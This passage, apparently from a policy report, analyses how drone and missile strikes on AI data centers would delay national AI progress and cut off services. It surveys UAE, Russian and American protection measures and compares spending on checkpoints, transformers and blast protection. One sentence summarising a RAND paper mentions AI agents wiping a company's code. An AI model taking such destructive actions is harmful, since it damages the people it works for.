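Losing knowledge could set a country back longer than losing hardware. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If an attack wiped out the latest year of improvements, the country would need 3.5 times as much hardware to do the same work. Adding it would take 16 months at 2.5-fold annual growth, compared with five months in the simple estimate for losing 90 percent of installed chips. The real loss would be smaller because researchers would remember many of the improvements and could find others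 in published papers. The comparison is still a reason to keep code and research records in several places.

Model weights matter more once AI does the research. A project that lost every copy of its best AI researcher model would have to go back to an older model or to people while it trained a replacement. The surviving chips would then produce less progress than the simulation assumes. The author also notes that a state seeking a longer delay could attack things other than compute. This is another reason not to treat three years as an upper limit for every kind of attack.

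After a strike, a government might also decide that superintelligence was not worth a wider war, or negotiate limits with the attacker. The simulation assumes the government does neither, so its results show how soon a determined country could finish but not how likely it is to try.

### The users left without AI

In the simulation, answering customers' queries adds nothing to progress, so the project recovers fastest when it stops answering them. People who already depend on AI would lose that service during the recovery.

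If a country lost 90 percent of its compute and kept building as planned, it would regain its old capacity in about eight months, averaging half that capacity in the meantime. If the government also pooled compute, giving the leading project nine-tenths of both surviving and new chips, all other users would share 1 percent of the original capacity on the first day and an average of 5 percent over the eight months. They would need about two and a half years to regain their old capacity.

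In the example above, pooling left the leading project with almost the same research compute as before the attack. The project might finish with little delay while hospitals, companies and government offices went without most of their AI for years. On a chart of delay to superintelligence, that outcome would count as a success for the defender.

The loss would be dangerous for some of those users. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes American agencies rapidly adopting AI that acts without human oversight or provides the main basis for federal decisions, and warns that data center failures could set off failures in other critical systems. A hospital that uses a model to sort emergency cases needs an answer within seconds, whether or not the next model gets trained. Pooling would leave an army that uses AI to plan supplies with the least service in the weeks just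 after an attack, when it needs that service most.

The attacker may also care more about disrupting current services than about delaying a future model. Clancy and Naugle consider it plausible that states will target data centers that train and serve military AI, and they add that states might try to damage an economy or a single industry. An attack that cut off an army's AI for a month could achieve its purpose without delaying superintelligence.

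Total capacity is a poor guide to how badly such services would suffer. If the most urgent uses took 5 percent of a country's compute before the attack, the surviving 10 percent could cover them, provided that the chips were connected, held the right models and served those uses first. But if the government pooled 9 percent for the leading project, only 1 percent would remain, and four-fifths of urgent requests would go unanswered. To meet them all, the government would have to reserve another 4 percent first, which would cut the project's share from 9 percent of the original capacity to 5.

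## What governments and developers protect, and what each should plan for

Governments rarely say whether they want to protect stored models, unfinished training runs or total computing capacity, but the measures they choose usually show which. Since the 2026 attacks, the United Arab Emirates and Russia have changed their plans for data centers, and researchers in Washington have proposed changes for the United States.

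### The UAE's campus becomes a network

The UAE originally planned to put 5 gigawatts of AI data centers on a ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi, with the local company G42 in charge. Officials began reviewing the plan soon after Iran started firing at the Gulf states, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. Four of Reuters' six sources now expect a network of data centers around the country. The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, will probably stay where it is, with some added protection against air attack. G42 says that work is progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details.

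Officials are also considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, interceptors, jamming equipment, and backup power and cooling. They may put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Spreading out the later phases would limit how much of the country's capacity one raid could destroy. The mountain sites would protect a few important services but add little to the capacity that survives an attack, since they would probably hold only a small share of the chips. None of Reuters' sources mentioned backing up weights or training runs, which is probably the job of the developers who use the chips.

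The benefit of dispersal will come late. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts are due this year at a site near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. Iran published a map of the site in April. If the later phases are also 1 gigawatt each, the largest site's share of the project will fall to half when the second site opens and to a fifth when the fifth opens.

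Iran could still reach all of those sites. An article in The Next Web mentions building outside the country as an alternative to hardening or going underground. The UAE already invests in Stargate's American data centers, part of the deal that gives it access to Nvidia chips. That investment would help the UAE after an attack only if it came with a contract to use some of the American capacity and Washington honored the contract in a crisis.

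### Russia ranks its data centers

Russia began tightening its rules before Ukraine hit Yandex. In late August, Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it, including from drones. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the rules also affect data centers that serve government agencies, banks and major service providers. Some operators had started to shield their outdoor equipment. Russia has also tried nets, metal barriers and smoke screens elsewhere, but according to a leaked document from the oil company Rosneft, many such defenses could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris.

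Yandex seems to have had some protection in October, when someone, or perhaps an automatic turret, fired small arms at the drones, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones are hitting Russia's biggest data centers* (2026). Meduza concludes that defenses at single sites cannot stop a massed strike and that Russia can provide layered air defense only around Moscow. Operators therefore have a poor choice between Moscow, which is well defended but a constant target, and a provincial site with little more than local guns.

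Later that month, a task force under Russia's digital ministry sorted critical data centers into three classes, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026). Damage to a K1 site would disrupt government functions for at least an hour, K2 sites support important regional or industrial systems, and K3 sites mainly matter to the company that owns them. The ministry wants new strategic sites built in bunkers, and asks operators of existing ones to make them harder to see from the air and add layers of defense. The state telecom company Rostelecom has already discussed moving some data centers underground with a mining company, according to Slashdot's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers* (2026).

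Because the classes protect services, a cluster that only trains a company's language models would probably fall into K3, even if Russia needed years to replace the chips. A government portal on cheap, ordinary servers could be K1. To protect national capacity, the ministry would also have to consider how long it would take to replace each site's equipment.

A November 2 decree goes further by giving owners of private data centers ten days to reserve 10 percent of their available space and capacity for the state, according to Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026). A government commission decides when to use the reserve and, if the Federal Security Service agrees, can also authorize the use of data centers abroad. *Russian private data center facilities face strict new rules following Putin orders* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that requisitions have a 24-hour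 time limit.

The decree reserves 10 percent of "available" computing capacity but adds no machines. Ukraine's strikes have hit data centers in six regions and left Russian cloud servers about 90 percent full, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Russian companies are allegedly looking abroad for data centers*. The reserve would therefore take roughly all the remaining free capacity if "available" means total capacity, but only about 1 percent of the total if it means unused capacity. Either way, the state has secured computing for its own services, and some companies are moving to Kazakhstan.

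### American proposals

American policy so far does more for rebuilding than for protection. In April 2026 President Trump issued two determinations on grid equipment and large energy projects under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government support industries that national defense depends on. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) discusses them as part of the effort to power new data centers. More transformer factories would also shorten the slowest step in rebuilding a damaged site, so the determinations serve national capacity even though nobody designed them for a war.

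Rules about protecting data centers are narrower. The Federal Data Center Enhancement Act told the General Services Administration to set minimum requirements for new data centers, covering power failures, physical intrusions, natural disasters and information security. Heritage Foundation's *Congress Should Stop Researching Data Center Threats and Start Protecting Them* criticizes the law for not guaranteeing protection against solar storms or electromagnetic pulses. The law also covers only the government's own data centers, so a developer can ignore it when designing a training campus.

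In April a House subcommittee debated whether data centers should have their own designation as critical infrastructure, according to the software company Skopenow (2026). *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) argues that governments should treat data centers as critical infrastructure and spread them out geographically. In Ukraine, such a status brings priority for air and cyber defense, guaranteed energy and international money for reconstruction, according to the Atlantic Council (2026). But the designation applies to a whole facility, so if a damaged campus has power for only one hall, someone still has to choose between continuing the training run and serving customers.

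American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls "continuity of compute" a national security priority. It recommends at least $500 billion in additional investment in AI compute generation by 2030, and $2 billion in cyber and physical defenses. Its stated goal is to keep vital national functions running, which depends on inference. Yet almost all of the money would go to increasing total compute, and the $2 billion for defenses is about 5 percent of the cost of a single 1-gigawatt site.

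In *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Rajic (2026) makes a more general call for physical protection, urging policymakers to consider the buildings as well as the data. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, doubts that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle or Google can reasonably promise their Gulf customers that the disruptions will not recur. Customers there should therefore plan for another outage, regardless of their contract terms.

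*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, is about the damage that AI systems themselves cause, such as agents wiping a company's code, rather than attacks on compute. Jackson argues that countries compete on the total benefits they get from AI over many years, minus such damage. By that standard, eight months without AI in hospitals and factories is a serious loss even if the next model arrives on time.

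Jackson's argument also suggests a cheap precaution, which is to stay able to work without AI. An organization that can work without its model for a week after a bad update can do the same after a drone strike. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. A water utility with enough trained operators to run the plant by hand doesn't need any of the accelerators that survive an attack, which leaves more for everyone else.

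### Four planners

The right mix of protection depends on who is planning. The table compares four planners and assumes that each has already made cheap off-site copies of its weights.

| Planner | Loss that hurts most | Period | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | The unfinished training run | Weeks to months | Dispersed checkpoints and a right to use other chips |
| State with many sites and a chip supply | The ability to keep building | Months to years | Rebuild, with hardening for a few scarce links |
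| State with few sites and imported chips | The accelerators | Years | Hardening and dispersal, with some capacity abroad |
| Military that needs constant inference | The running service | Seconds to days | Several hardened sites, all running before the attack |

Storing checkpoints at distant sites is an easy decision for a developer. Keeping 30 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model and the training data at each of three distant sites would cost roughly $400,000 a year, while repeating sixty days of work on 100,000 GPUs would cost about $540 million. The storage is worth buying even if the yearly chance of losing that work is only one in a thousand.

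Chips are the expensive part of a backup. Instead of leaving a cluster idle, a developer could pay another company for the right to take over its accelerators in an emergency, which should cost much less. This would work well after the loss of one site, but after a national attack every developer would use its rights at once, and the government might seize the chips. A contract with a provider in another country would at least avoid that seizure.

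A state like the United States has less reason to worry about any one site, since it could replace the loss of even half its capacity in about five months if it kept building. It should concentrate on whatever could stop construction, such as shortages of transformers, crews and chips. Vogt and Kollars, in their Modern War Institute article, expect that having most sites at home will protect large countries from all but the most aggressive attacks. But if the United States lost its chip supply from Taiwan, it would have to plan more like a country that depends on imports.

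Each accelerator saved from an attack is worth more to a state that imports its chips, because replacing one takes longer. Suppose one country can replace a destroyed chip in nine months and another needs three years. A wall that saves the chip preserves four times as much computing in the second country. States that import their chips also have fewer sites to protect. The UAE is one of these states. Russia also belongs in this group, despite having 181 data centers, because it has so much trouble replacing AI chips.

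Capacity abroad helps small states only while they can reach it. The Atlantic Council points out that Ukraine's move to foreign servers in 2022 protected its data from missiles but left the country dependent on contested networks. Vogt and Kollars suggest that China could press Malaysia to deny American firms access to data centers there. A small state should therefore keep enough accelerators at home for emergency services, even if most of its spare capacity is overseas.

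A military has the least time to recover from an attack on its compute. Losing AI can slow its decisions and disrupt its logistics, as an op-ed in CyberScoop argues, and replacement chips would arrive too late to help in the current battle. The Lowy Institute notes that the largest cloud companies can normally shift work between regions, but not when a government has built classified systems too deeply into one provider's infrastructure. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, two of the Pentagon's main computing networks rely on the same commercial power and servers as industry. A military would therefore have to install its models and enough accelerators at several sites in advance, and keep them running.

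The extra capacity this requires is easy to calculate. If *n* equal sites must carry the full load after any *k* of them fail, the military has to build

*n* / (*n* − *k*)

times the capacity it needs. To survive the loss of one site, it needs double capacity with two sites but only 1.25 times with five. To survive the loss of two, it needs triple capacity with three sites and about 1.67 times with five. Amazon's UAE region lost two zones out of three, so a military should plan for at least two failures. It can do this for one inference service far more easily than for a training campus. The secure inference centers that RAND has designed would suit this job if a military built several of them.

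Where the military puts these sites also affects civilians. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) stress in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about location and protection can determine the risk to civilians once a war starts. If an army runs its targeting model in the same building as hospital records, a strike on the model also hits the records. Separate military sites would cost more, but would put some distance between civilian data centers and the fighting.

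### Spending $3 billion four ways

This invented example illustrates how much each kind of protection helps. Suppose a country has twenty AI sites of 1 gigawatt each, and an attack disables five of them, destroying all their power transformers and half of their server halls. One of the five belongs to a developer on day 60 of a 100-day training run, which uses 200 megawatts of the site's power. Replacing the halls takes 15 months, the chips 9 months and the transformers 30 months.

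The defender had $3 billion to spend beforehand. Only the price of the second cluster comes from a real project, Stargate UAE. The other prices are assumptions:

- **Off-site copies** cost $20 million a year, including fast links, guards and regular restore tests, or $100 million over five years.
- **A second cluster** costs $30 billion per gigawatt, so $3 billion buys 100 megawatts, enough to continue the run at half speed.
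- **Blast protection** costs $600 million per site and halves the damage there.
- **Spare transformers** cost $100 million per site, and crews can install them in three months.

The table measures lost national capacity in gigawatt-months. A 1-gigawatt site that is out for a month loses one gigawatt-month. With no preparation, the five sites lose a total of 150. The developer spends 10 days finding a half-speed cluster, and the training run ends on day 270, as in the earlier 100-day case.

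| Purchase | Weights | Training run | National capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-site copies ($0.1 billion) | Very likely survive | Ends on day 150 | Saves nothing |
| Second cluster ($3 billion) | Gives them somewhere to run | Ends on day 260, or day 140 with off-site copies | Adds 3 gigawatt-months |
| Blast protection for five sites ($3 billion) | Helps copies kept on site | May continue on site, if its hall survives | Saves 75, or nothing if the attacker hits other sites |
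| Spare transformers for five sites ($0.5 billion) | No effect | Arrive too late to help | Saves 105 |

Copies save the training run 120 days and use only $100 million of the $3 billion budget. Spending the rest on more copies would make no sense. The second cluster saves only 10 more days if the developer could have found other chips in 10 days. But if the search took 200 days, the run would end on day 340 without the cluster and on day 140 with it. A developer should therefore pay for a second cluster if it expects everyone to be looking for chips at the same time. It can use the cluster for experiments or customers until it is needed.

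Spare transformers do the most for national capacity because they let the surviving servers restart after three months instead of 30. They can also go to whichever site needs them, whereas a wall protects only the site it surrounds. Walling five of the twenty sites would save about 19 gigawatt-months on average if the attacker chose its five targets at random, but nothing if it attacked only unwalled sites.

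The assumed price of transformers could be far too low. At ten times that price, $3 billion would buy three sets and save 63 gigawatt-months, which is still more than walls would save if the attacker chose targets at random. Owners would also have to standardize their equipment, since a transformer built for one site's voltage may not fit another.

Spare chips are a much worse purchase. At Epoch AI's prices, replacing the servers and networks in the destroyed halls would cost $65 billion, so $3 billion would replace less than 5 percent of them. Chips in a warehouse also become outdated. Running the spare chips in another city makes more sense, and amounts to buying the second cluster.

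The answer changes for a country with only five such sites and a three-year wait for chips. Its $3 billion pays for blast protection at every site, so an attacker has no unprotected site to hit instead. Blast protection saves about 83 gigawatt-months. Spare transformers save about 68, because they restore power to many halls that still have no chips. Buying both, for $3.5 billion, saves 116 gigawatt-months.

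In the country with twenty sites, a reasonable split would be $100 million for copies, $1 billion for ten sets of transformers and $1.8 billion for protecting three sites. The government should choose those three for what they do rather than for their size, because an attacker kept from the largest sites can find nearly as much capacity to attack elsewhere.

### Who should pay

Private owners will protect some sites without being told to. On the assumptions above, $600 million of blast protection would save about $19 billion in an attack, half the cost of the site. An owner without insurance should pay for it if the chance of such an attack over the life of the site is above roughly 3 percent, which is much more plausible near Abu Dhabi than in rural Texas. Insurers may also push owners to protect their sites, since covering data centers in the Gulf has become more expensive, according to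 the Council on Foreign Relations article.

Almost anyone can afford some physical protection. Autonomy Global's *Drone Threat to Data Centers* recommends stretching cables over cooling equipment, putting mesh cages around generators and enclosing critical power equipment in concrete. In the United States, most of these measures need no regulatory approval. Even so, Ginger Matchett of the Atlantic Council told Egypt Independent that data center owners had focused largely on cyberattacks.

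When data center owners decide what to protect, they don't count what the rest of the country would lose in an attack. If a site shuts down, its owner loses equipment and revenue but doesn't bear the harm from delays at a hospital or supply shortages in an army. The owner also has no reason to keep spare accelerators so that a competitor can finish a training run. Private firms will therefore protect their own property reasonably well where the danger is obvious, but will protect national capacity only incidentally.

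Russia relies on compulsion, which may raise prices for customers. The head of one Russian hosting company told the newspaper Kommersant that capital spending would rise significantly and eventually raise users' costs. The Insider puts the possible price increase at up to 10 percent. If the 10 percent reserve for the state applies only to free capacity, it also gives owners a reason to keep fewer spare machines, because those with more would have to set more aside.

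Spare transformers are the best use of public money. If twenty owners each kept a set, they would spend $2 billion in total. A shared stock of ten sets would cost half as much and cover the loss of any ten sites. No single owner would build that stock for the others, but a government could build it and charge every owner a small fee.

When a drone hits a data center, local police and fire crews arrive long before the army does. Goldenberg (2026) argues in *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* that police chiefs and sheriffs need a place in the planning, and that the industry should help with preparation and training. A rural county that hosts a $38 billion campus can hardly pay for that preparation and training alone.

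### A few services or the whole total

The UAE, with its mountain sites, and Russia, with its K1 class, both prioritize a few services over total capacity, which is much cheaper than protecting everything. If urgent uses need 5 percent of the twenty-site country's compute, or 1 gigawatt, three sites of 0.5 gigawatts each could still meet that need after losing any one. Protecting those three would cost $900 million at the assumed price, compared with $12 billion for all twenty.

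Spending the $12 billion to protect every site would still preserve more capacity than the cheaper plan. Suppose an attack disables 90 percent of unprotected capacity but only 45 percent of protected capacity. Protecting every site would leave 11 gigawatts working, compared with about 2.7 gigawatts if only the urgent services were protected. Under the cheaper plan, most companies and researchers would have to wait for the country to rebuild.

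Even without protection, the 2 gigawatts that survive would cover the urgent services once the government had reassigned the chips. Protected inference sites are therefore most valuable in the first hours and days, before it has done so. An army or an ambulance service needs them, but a tax office that can wait a week probably doesn't.

Protected sites also have disadvantages. An enemy that can identify them knows where the most important services are and may hit them first. The government also has to decide in advance which services are urgent, and it will leave some out. After the Yandex attacks, The Insider reported that people with diabetes had lost access to glucose-monitoring apps, which few officials would have listed as strategic.

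Using many small sites would make each one a less attractive target. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, quoted in *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures*, agrees that this is more resilient, but warns that it is harder to build, costs more to maintain and is less effective, since every site needs current data. Better software could remove some of the inefficiency, according to the article. For AI, small sites suit inference well, but a country that broke up all its big sites would have trouble training its next model even if nobody attacked.
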